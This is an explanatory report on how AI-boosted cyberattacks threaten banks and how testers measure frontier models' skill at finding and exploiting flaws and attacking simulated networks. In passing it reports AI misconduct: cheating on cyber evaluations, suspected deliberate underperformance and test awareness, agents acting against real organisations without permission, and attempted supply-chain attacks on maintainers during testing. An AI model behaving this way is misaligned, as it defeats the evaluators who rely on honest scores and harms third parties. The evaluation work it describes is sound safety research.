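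Financial authorities are concerned that banks have less time to repair flaws, are more likely to suffer a successful break-in, and depend more on the same providers. Some of their evidence covers organisations in general, not only banks. Of the breaches that Verizon studied, 31 percent began with an exploited vulnerability and 13 percent with stolen or misused passwords. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities that the US cyber security agency considers critical, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The fall suggests that many organisations were already struggling with the number of patches before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

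The paper is less convincing on how much time defenders have left. It says the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk from weeks to minutes, while the ESRB says it has shrunk from weeks to hours. Both figures describe how fast someone can produce an exploit, which is only one part of an attack, as Crisanto and colleagues acknowledge.

Most of their recommendations concern speed. Boards should understand the threat well enough to decide quickly, and banks should patch continuously instead of waiting for a scheduled date. They cite British industry guidance in which repair times are expected to fall from weeks to days and sometimes hours. Because some attacks will succeed anyway, banks should rehearse recovery under realistic conditions. Banks should find out which providers they share with others, test recovery together with those providers, and have a workable way to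 leave them.

AI developers are also becoming such providers. If many banks come to rely on one model for defence, a technical fault or a government order could cause them all to lose access at once. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority calls the risk of losing access through a government order "sovereign access" risk. Crisanto and colleagues also recommend that banks using AI agents, which can act on their own, log what the agents do, limit their access to data and tools, require human approval for important actions and keep a reliable way to stop them.

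The supervisors reviewed, from Canada to South Africa, have mostly tightened existing practice instead of writing special rules for AI. Germany's BaFin has created a division for short "IT spotlight" inspections, and Singapore's monetary authority has set up a task force with the banks' association to share methods of defence.

The ESRB is more pessimistic. It finds that no fully effective framework for reducing the risk exists, and that banks acting individually won't be enough when they share the vulnerable software. Working faster inside each bank doesn't solve this, because even banks that could install a patch within an hour would still have to wait for the supplier or a volunteer maintainer to write it.

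The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) identifies a larger "blast radius", the amount of damage that one breach can do, as the main danger to the financial system. It calls for governments to work with the private sector because firms have too little incentive to protect others. The IMF also thinks AI could reduce shared exposure by removing flaws before software goes into use, but it expects this benefit only where firms pay for integration, governance and human oversight (*Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks*, 2026).

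The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) judged the financial system resilient overall but found that rapid advances in AI, together with unequal access to it, had increased cyber and operational risks. The Bank called this "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability" (quoted in AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*). UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, reports that the Bank plans to consult with its supervisory arm on rules for managing cyber and technology risk.

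### How do supervisors find out whether banks are ready?

The most realistic check is an attack by invited testers on a bank's live systems. The Bank of England has run such a scheme, CBEST, since 2014, and EU central banks followed in 2018 with a common framework, TIBER-EU. Specialists first study who would want to attack the bank and how those attackers usually work. Testers then imitate them over several weeks or months, while only a few people at the bank know about the exercise. Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders review the attack, and the bank agrees with its supervisor on what to fix. Since January 2025, DORA has required EU firms selected by authorities to undergo such a test at least every three years.

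If the testers used a frontier model, such a test could show whether a bank notices an intruder that works much faster than a person. Criminals in 2025 already took only 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they entered to another, according to CrowdStrike figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite. At that speed, a bank that took three days to discover the testers would be far too late.

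But a bank that passed in 2024 faced testers who didn't have today's models. Testers must also avoid causing real damage, so they stop before wiping a database or halting payments, and the test doesn't show whether the bank could survive that. Most tests cover a single bank, though DORA allows several firms to test a shared supplier together, which is closer to the danger in the ten-bank example. Even if the testers in a joint test find no unknown flaws, a better model might.

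Limits on tolerable outage take a different approach that doesn't require predicting the attacker. British firms must decide how long each important service can be down before causing intolerable harm, and since March 2025 they have had to show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. A bank might decide that customers can do without payments for two days. It must then show that it can rebuild the payment system within that time, whether a person or a model wrote the attack.

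Such a limit is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. A two-day recovery may depend on clean backups, engineers from an outside supplier and other banks that can process urgent payments in the meantime. If other banks need the same engineers at the same time, the plan fails even though each bank's own calculation was reasonable.

Scenario exercises can expose this problem by bringing the firms together. Participants hear about an imaginary attack and have to decide whom to call, which services to restore first and what to tell the public. Supervisors also use scenarios to examine individual banks. In 2024, the ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond if an attack got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. It had 28 of them carry out an actual recovery test.

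These exercises assume that the attack succeeds, so they don't measure how likely a model is to cause one. Supervisors can still use what they know about models when designing them. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest exercises in which attackers compromise a supplier's software and leave defenders less time than usual. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks will come at machine speed, and it is working with the industry to develop a new test of response and recovery.

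### Why haven't past attacks caused a financial crisis?

Attackers have targeted banks for decades, and the financial system has kept working. In 2016, thieves tried to transfer almost $1 billion out of Bangladesh's central bank and stole $81 million, but banks in other countries opened as usual the next day. Banks hold reserves against losses, central banks can lend to a firm that is short of cash, and most customers will put up with a day without their banking app.

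Many attackers also have reasons to hold back. A ransomware gang wants its victims to be able to pay, and a state that trades with the rest of the world would suffer if the payment system collapsed. An AI model that makes attacks cheaper doesn't remove these motives.

The ESRB accepts that most past incidents stayed local, but argues that this depended on attacks rarely succeeding, seldom overlapping and being expensive to coordinate, all of which could change. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that the computing for a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models. These prices are for an attempt, however, and a cheaper model may not complete the attack.

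The ten-bank example shows how much a higher rate of success could matter. If each bank's independent risk rose from 2 to 10 percent, the probability that at least five fail in the same period would rise about 2,200 times, from about 7 in 10 million to about 16 in 10,000. But banks could absorb five two-day outages spread over a year, one at a time. To threaten the system, the outages would have to fall within the same few days, which is unlikely unless someone coordinates them or the banks share a weakness.

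A coordinated attack through a shared supplier has happened before, though it does not fully support either side's case. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid destructive software called NotPetya in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program. It hit banks, government offices and companies within hours and spread to firms abroad, causing damage that the White House later estimated at about $10 billion. The hackers did not need an AI model. Ukraine's banking system recovered, but NotPetya was not designed to corrupt account balances or to attack the central systems that settle payments.

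In the ESRB's most severe scenario, a state outside the top rank of cyber powers obtains a frontier model and uses it to enter payment, clearing and settlement systems. It disrupts them all at once while spreading false information to frighten depositors. This attacker wants a crisis, so the usual restraint doesn't apply, and the model gives it skills it previously lacked. Restricting access to the model would help if it kept such a state from gaining those skills until operators had repaired their systems.

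The evidence so far supports only the first step of this argument, that more software flaws are being found. Publicly reported critical vulnerabilities rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, who caution that a growing software industry and more researchers also push up the count. The increase may even mean that defenders are finding flaws first, and the ESRB expects defence to gain more than attack in the long run. Its warning about the years before then depends on whether attackers can use the extra flaws to carry out several successful attacks on financial firms at the same time.

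## How is a model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws tested?

Developers test a frontier model's hacking skill before release, and often invite outside firms or government bodies to test it too. Testers first used multiple-choice questions, then puzzles from hacking competitions, and now measure particular skills such as exploiting a flaw, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Irregular is a security firm that tests models for OpenAI and other developers.

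A realistic test reveals more about the danger to real software, but it is harder to repeat and grade. Testers also have to guard against contamination, where a model has seen the answers in its training data and its score partly measures memory.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model receives a small program or website that someone has deliberately made vulnerable, along with tools for examining it. The testers hide a string of characters, called the flag, where an ordinary user couldn't read it. The model succeeds if it submits exactly that string, so a computer can mark the test.

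Competitors often publish their solutions after a contest, so a model may have been trained on them. Changing the flag, the text submitted to prove a challenge is solved, stops the model from submitting the published one, but the model may still reproduce the published method. Testers therefore write new challenges, keep them private and block internet access during the test.

OpenAI's scores on such challenges rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. But the challenges are often unrealistic. The solver knows that each one contains an exploitable flaw, whereas someone examining a bank's payment software doesn't know whether it has one. Good results on short tasks also didn't carry over to longer ones. GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate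 security skills but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios it was given, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*.

### Known flaws in real programs

A more realistic test uses a known flaw in real software. The model receives the unpatched program and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Testers then run the input on both the unpatched and patched versions. If only the unpatched version crashes, the model has reproduced the described flaw. CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built from flaws in open-source software, works this way.

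Contamination is a serious problem in these tests because the bug report, the patch and sometimes the crashing input are public, so the model may have trained on them. Withholding them during the test doesn't undo that training, but testers can choose flaws that became public after the model's training data ends.

An exploit test requires a model to do more than cause a crash. According to a summary by hugobowne, Anthropic gave its models 50 categories of crashes in Firefox 147 and a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory. A web page's code cannot normally do this, and it is very unlikely to happen by accident, so a copied secret is good evidence of success. Anthropic ran five trials for each category, 250 in all. The setup lacked the browser's process sandbox, which confines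 any code an attacker manages to run, so a success there would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

In ExploitGym, the testers specify a vulnerability and the model has to exploit it on a remote target. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work. It succeeded in 48.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). A variant of the test adds a service that the model has no permission to attack and checks whether the model leaves it alone. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 99.93 percent of tests, even without safety instructions.

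GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on another exploit test, ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected contamination. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then built an internal version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that were made public between June and August 2026. The model's knowledge ends on 30 April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, so it should not have seen those disclosures in training. During the test, the model also found two zero-days, in addition to the known flaws the tasks started from, and used them in an exploit.

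### Searching for zero-days

In the most realistic test, the model gets current software and no hint of where a flaw might be. Mythos Preview's search of FFmpeg was one such test. The model succeeds if it reports a flaw that other people can reproduce, and the software's maintainers can confirm that the flaw is new. Contamination is a much smaller problem because nobody has published the answer.

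These searches are strong evidence of skill, but they are difficult to compare. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that results depend on the choice of software, the timing, the tools, the operators and luck. Once testers disclose a flaw, they cannot reuse it as a clean test. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker, for example because the vulnerable code doesn't run in the product as customers use it. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because either the model is weak or the software had no flaws within its reach.

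Irregular designed its FrontierCyber test to make such searches comparable. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Each has an objective that the testers can verify, such as altering a text message on a phone through an app that has permission only to read messages. Some challenges may require a zero-day, and others only a known flaw in a realistic setup.

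GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular had sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and the newer model did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular's predictions of difficulty are therefore a poor guide to how well these models perform. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, which is better evidence of a limit. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

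GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in widely used products. One, in an open-source database system, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the people who can fix them, and has withheld the details because some products may still be vulnerable.

### What did the tests of GPT-6.2 find?

OpenAI published the results for its next models in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts to exploit V8 and Chrome flaws disclosed between June and August. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model for everyday work, did so in 50.5 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5 percent.

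The difference between the two new models could easily be chance. If OpenAI made ten attempts at each of 20 flaws, for example, the three scores would correspond to 107, 101 and 63 successes out of 200. The gap of 44 between the highest and lowest scores is less likely to be chance, though 20 flaws from one browser would still be a small sample.

Contamination may also explain some of the improvement. The flaws were new to GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 came out in November. If its training data runs past June, that data may include information about some of the flaws or their patches.

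Irregular's tests give less reason to think that GPT-6.2 Astra is much better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Irregular's results show no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra again found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model solved the 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target.

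OpenAI's and Irregular's results can both be right, because a model may get better at exploiting browser flaws without getting better at finding flaws in other products. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz suspects, mainly from its biology results, that it sometimes performs below its ability. If he is right and the same is true of the cyber tests, their scores understate what the model can do.

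### How long a task can a model complete?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, combines results from many small tasks into a single figure called a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80 percent.

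AISI tests models on self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It assigns each task a length, meaning the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then records how often a model succeeds and works out how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

A common formula for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*). Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose *h* is 64 minutes and *k* is 1. For a 16-minute task, *t*/*h* is 0.25, so the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80 percent. The model's 80 percent horizon is therefore 16 minutes.

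AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that are similar to those in the tests and take an expert 16 minutes. The model might need more or less time.

AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable model at each point in time. In November 2025, it estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* repeated this as a rough figure for "some cyber tasks". By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

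Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether the results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate is based on only a few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The limited data on long tasks is a bigger weakness. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of them.

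Mythos Preview completed all six tasks every time. Such a test is saturated, meaning that models do too well on it for it to measure their ability properly. To find a model's 80 percent horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to fail a fifth of the time. If the model hardly ever fails, the results would look much the same whether its horizon was 15 hours or 50.

Harder tests may not solve the problem for long. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to defeat, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Saturation can also make progress look slower than it is, because if a model scores 95 percent, its successor can score at most five points higher, however much better it is.

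### What changes a score when the model stays the same?

Testers usually limit how much text a model may read and write on a task, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates horizons. Without this limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and the sixth every time without it. On simulated networks, AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens and thinks models would probably do better with more.

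The limit makes models easier to compare, but an attacker doesn't have to follow it. Someone who expects to earn a million dollars from an exploit can afford to let the model work for much longer than a tester who has hundreds of tasks to run.

Test results also depend on the tools a model is given. A model can't run a program by itself, so testers connect it to software, called a scaffold, that carries out its commands and returns the results. A scaffold might also save notes or provide a debugger, which shows what a program was doing when it crashed. AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold and says this too understates what models can do.

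The number of attempts can matter as much as the budget. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can understand programs without seeing the source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of tasks on its first attempt and 99.2 percent within four, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 55.9 to 68.7 percent. If each of Sol's attempts had an independent 55.9 percent chance of success, it would have solved about 96 percent of tasks within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). It solved far fewer because it tended to fail at the same tasks each time. For an attacker who needs only one working exploit, the score after several attempts is often more relevant than the first-attempt score, as long as the failures don't alert anyone.

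The target's configuration also affects the result. In one of OpenAI's expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's sandbox, but investigators found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In Irregular's challenges, GPT-6 Astra took over a process in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the whole browser.

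Safeguards can greatly lower a model's score. When OpenAI gave its models requests involving advanced techniques such as chains of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent and the standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5 percent, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Safeguards may not account for the whole difference, because GPT-5.6-Cyber is a separate version of the model.

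Testers switch safeguards off because a refusal would hide the model's skill, and because an attacker might find a jailbreak or steal the model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect public deployment because safeguards were off. OpenAI's ExploitBench results for GPT-6 Astra likewise show what approved defenders could get through its Daybreak programme, not what the public could. A more capable model can also be more restricted. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on the browser test, but Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges the new model's tighter restrictions make it less useful for permitted security work.

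These effects make a low score weaker evidence than a high one. A model that copies the secret has shown it can do so under the test's conditions, but one that fails might have succeeded with more tokens, a better scaffold or a fifth attempt.

### Does a high score mean that attackers gain much?

Most of these tests measure a model's skill but not how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. A new model that solves 60 percent of a set of exploit tasks would add little if criminals could already solve 55 percent with models anyone can buy, but a great deal if they could solve only 5 percent.

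A direct test of uplift would give the same tasks to two groups of people with similar skills, one using the new model and the other using the best tools already available. Such a test is slower and more expensive than running a model alone, and few professional criminals would take part. But it would include the effect of people correcting the model when they notice it taking a wrong approach, which the usual tests miss. A score for the model alone can therefore understate uplift as well as overstate it.

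Most tests of isolated flaws also leave out much of the attacker's work. In an exploit test, the testers choose the target, supply a copy of the software and often point to the flaw, and nobody is watching for an intruder. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that isolated tasks also miss the uncertainty of a real campaign and how its steps depend on one another.

Progress can also be uneven across the skills an attacker needs. On Irregular's short tasks for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent success, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the evasion tasks, it scored 52 percent, against the older model's 51 percent. An attacker whose main problem is getting caught would gain much less from the new model than its vulnerability score suggests.

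## Can a model carry out a whole attack on a network?

Several models have completed whole attacks on simulated company networks without human help. The first did so in April 2026, on a network with weak security. By December, two newer models had done it on a network that its builders had tried to secure. Neither network had a security team watching for intruders, so the tests are much better evidence about organisations without such a team than about those with one.

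### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can attempt attacks without harming real systems. Its computers are software running on the testers' own machines, but they have accounts, files and services like those in an office. For AISI's early ranges, experts arranged vulnerabilities into a chain from a first foothold in the network to a final objective.

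One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, according to the firm's *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026). The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must find out which machines exist, obtain other users' logins, move from machine to machine and work out how an unfamiliar program behaves. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The record of a run can grow longer than the model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses the earlier part.

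Testers score a run by how far the model gets. Most models don't finish, so a pass-or-fail score wouldn't distinguish a model that got stuck on step 31 from one that never left the first machine. A criminal could also profit from an incomplete attack by selling the logins collected along the way.

A computer can do this marking. This suits AISI, which often has only a short time with a model before release, as one of its researchers explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. But automatic marking doesn't show how a model reached the objective. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On a range, a model might succeed by exploiting a fault in the simulation that a real company's network wouldn't have, so testers also need to read the record of what it did.

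### Why a chain is harder than its steps

A model that looks only slightly better on single tasks can be far better at whole attacks. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, a single failure ends it, and a model has a 95 percent chance of completing each step. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.95³², or about 19 percent. With a 98 percent chance per step, that would rise to about 52 percent.

The ability to recover from mistakes matters even more. If the model at 95 percent notices each failure and can retry the step once with the same odds, its chance of completing each step rises to 99.75 percent and its chance of finishing the attack to about 92 percent. This may be partly why larger budgets help. On a real network, the model may not get a second try, because a few wrong passwords can lock an account or alert somebody.

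Real steps aren't independent, either. A password the model finds in the second hour may not become useful until the ninth, after the scaffold has condensed the record containing it. A wrong conclusion about one machine can waste the rest of the run. The model also has to decide for itself what to attempt next.

Models used to be much worse at multi-step tasks than at single steps. In an April 2025 competition, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges, matching 403 human teams, but the humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports these figures from the organiser, Hack The Box, which sells cyber ranges.

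### The Last Ones

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026 it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The three successful runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

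A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both versions had the same name, so a published score can be out of date even when the developer has not announced a new model.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good. A 95 percent interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, a model would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts, and if it were 65 percent, three or fewer successes would be equally rare. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 26 to 88 percent, so the two intervals overlap widely.

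If the two versions' nine successes and eleven failures were dealt at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37 percent of the time. The newer version may well be better, but chance alone could easily produce such a gap. With 100 attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would be about 21 to 40 percent and 50 to 70 percent, and the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

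More attempts would not show how the model would perform on other networks, because every attempt faces the same 32 steps. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access to them. The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some sceptics doubt such scores mean much, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected immediate disaster. But GPT-5.5 was released with safeguards that AISI's capability tests are not meant to measure, and attackers may take months to learn to use a new tool. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore better evidence about the short-term effects of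 that release than about what an attacker could do with a model without safeguards.

### Zero Energy

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, which helped build this range too, takes part in OpenAI's trusted access programme, so it has ties to the company whose models did best.

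Office staff, administrators and researchers at the fictional company have separate account systems, so a stolen office login doesn't automatically give access to the research computers. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the company signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on its machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

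AISI did not plant a route to the objective. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. This rules out the simplest explanation for the models' success, that they followed a trail the testers had left. It doesn't show that the models are better than skilled human attackers, because a design review is less thorough than an attempted break-in.

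To pass, a model had to submit the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. A password hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and an attacker can use this one to take control of the network's Windows machines. The model received this objective but no hints, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. A hash is practically impossible to guess, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model obtained it.

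AISI published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which AISI left out of the count. If AISI had counted it as a failure, the lower end of the 95 percent interval would have fallen from about 72 to 62 percent, which makes little difference to the conclusion. For GPT-6.2 Astra the interval starts at about 74 percent, so even a perfect score in 12 attempts is compatible with a model that fails one time in five.

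Mathur doesn't give the number of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the model's failure harder to interpret. If it failed in all of 12 attempts, a true success rate above about 26 percent would be unlikely, but if it made only 3 attempts, the rate could plausibly be as high as 71 percent.

GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how poorly scores on short tasks can predict performance on long ones. It averaged 94 percent on Irregular's short network attack tasks, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent. From those scores alone, the two models would seem nearly equal.

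The two Astra models formed guesses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. This approach seems to be why they succeeded, and AISI had not seen it on its earlier ranges. It suggests the models could cope with some networks unlike any in their training, though a single range can't show how many.

The attack took the models many hours but cost little. Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of tokens. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times what AISI allows per task when it estimates time horizons. But the $50 figure is based on public prices, and a member of the public who paid them would also face the model's safeguards. It also leaves out the attacker's other expenses, such as getting into the network and dealing with whatever the model finds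 there.

AISI considers the improvement since April substantial. It raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, but the models still improved faster than it expected, according to cursdeguvernare.ro.

### How the test conditions affect the result

Zero Energy's security software worked automatically, and no person or AI system investigated its warnings, shut down a suspicious machine or changed a stolen password. A security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra's. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evasion, which is another reason to think a good team might catch it. But an attacker could start on a Friday evening, and a small company may have nobody to check the warnings before Monday.

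AISI also switched off a set of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on simulated computers. Credential Guard keeps certain login secrets in an isolated part of memory. It might have blocked some of the routes the models used, or only made them look for others. The machines also lacked patches issued since September. A company that patches promptly would be safer in this respect, though many companies are slower.

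The result doesn't necessarily contradict Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy "hardened", but that doesn't mean every protection its software offers was turned on. A network can lack some of those protections and still have much better security than The Last Ones.

A faulty router setting let the models reach protected internal servers from the start, although they still had no logins, Help Net Security reported. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The test therefore shows what the models could do from inside the network, but it doesn't show that they could have got in from the internet. AISI plans to correct the setting and test the models from both outside and inside the network.

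The fault weakens the result less than it might seem, because attackers can enter a network with a single stolen password, as they did in the Colonial Pipeline attack, and security firms often test how far an intruder could get after that. But the fault does remove an obstacle that would have taken extra time to get past and might have made some runs fail.

The network was small and entirely on the fictional company's premises. Most organisations now rent some of their computing and login services from cloud providers, and AISI calls a network without any cloud services unusual. Zero Energy also had no real users and none of the old, neglected machines that accumulate in a working company. This made it harder to attack, because there were no employees to trick or neglected servers to exploit. However, its small size made it quicker to explore, and there was no cloud provider that might notice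 strange logins.

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, as is usual in capability tests, so the result does not show that anyone could get the same help from the public versions. Other conditions may have held the models back, and AISI regards its findings as a minimum for what they can do. It thinks a person guiding the models could improve the results, but it did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. The models also had no internet access during the runs, a precaution that matters because AISI had previously found agents in a cyber test acting against real people and organisations without permission.

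### What the NCSC concluded

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up in capability. He also said it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, and offers no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Most importantly, Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, and he observed that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. The reasoning is plausible, because if nobody is watching either network, a model that can defeat good security should also be able to defeat poor security. But Haigh gives no figure for the share, and the NCSC has not tested the models on a sample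 of real companies.

The claim is also about capability with safeguards off. A criminal has to get around the safeguards on a public version, unless they wait for an open-weight model of similar skill, which Haigh expects in 2027. Mathur is more pessimistic than either British agency and writes that the barriers between a test and a real attack may not meaningfully stop an attacker. AISI says these barriers are important, but the Zero Energy results don't show how effective they are.

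According to Diario TI, Haigh expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time. He therefore recommends continuous monitoring and rehearsed plans for isolating and restoring systems. He also advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, to take systems off the internet unless they need to be there, and to patch the rest within hours.

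Few owners of industrial equipment can patch that fast. The NCSC advises owners to replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an attacker may already be inside. Haigh acknowledges that these measures are familiar. The test results are a reason to adopt them sooner, and a company can do so whether or not developers restrict their models.

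### Industrial control systems and banks

The Last Ones and Zero Energy simulate ordinary company networks. AISI's range for operational technology, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In spring 2026, neither the first version of Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could finish it. Both got stuck on the conventional computers they had to pass through to reach the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI therefore cautioned that Mythos Preview's failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology.

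AISI then reported in May that the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first model to do so. In those three runs it must have dealt with the control system as well as the office computers. The same version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, even though that attack has more than four times as many steps. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, though with ten attempts on each range the difference could be chance.

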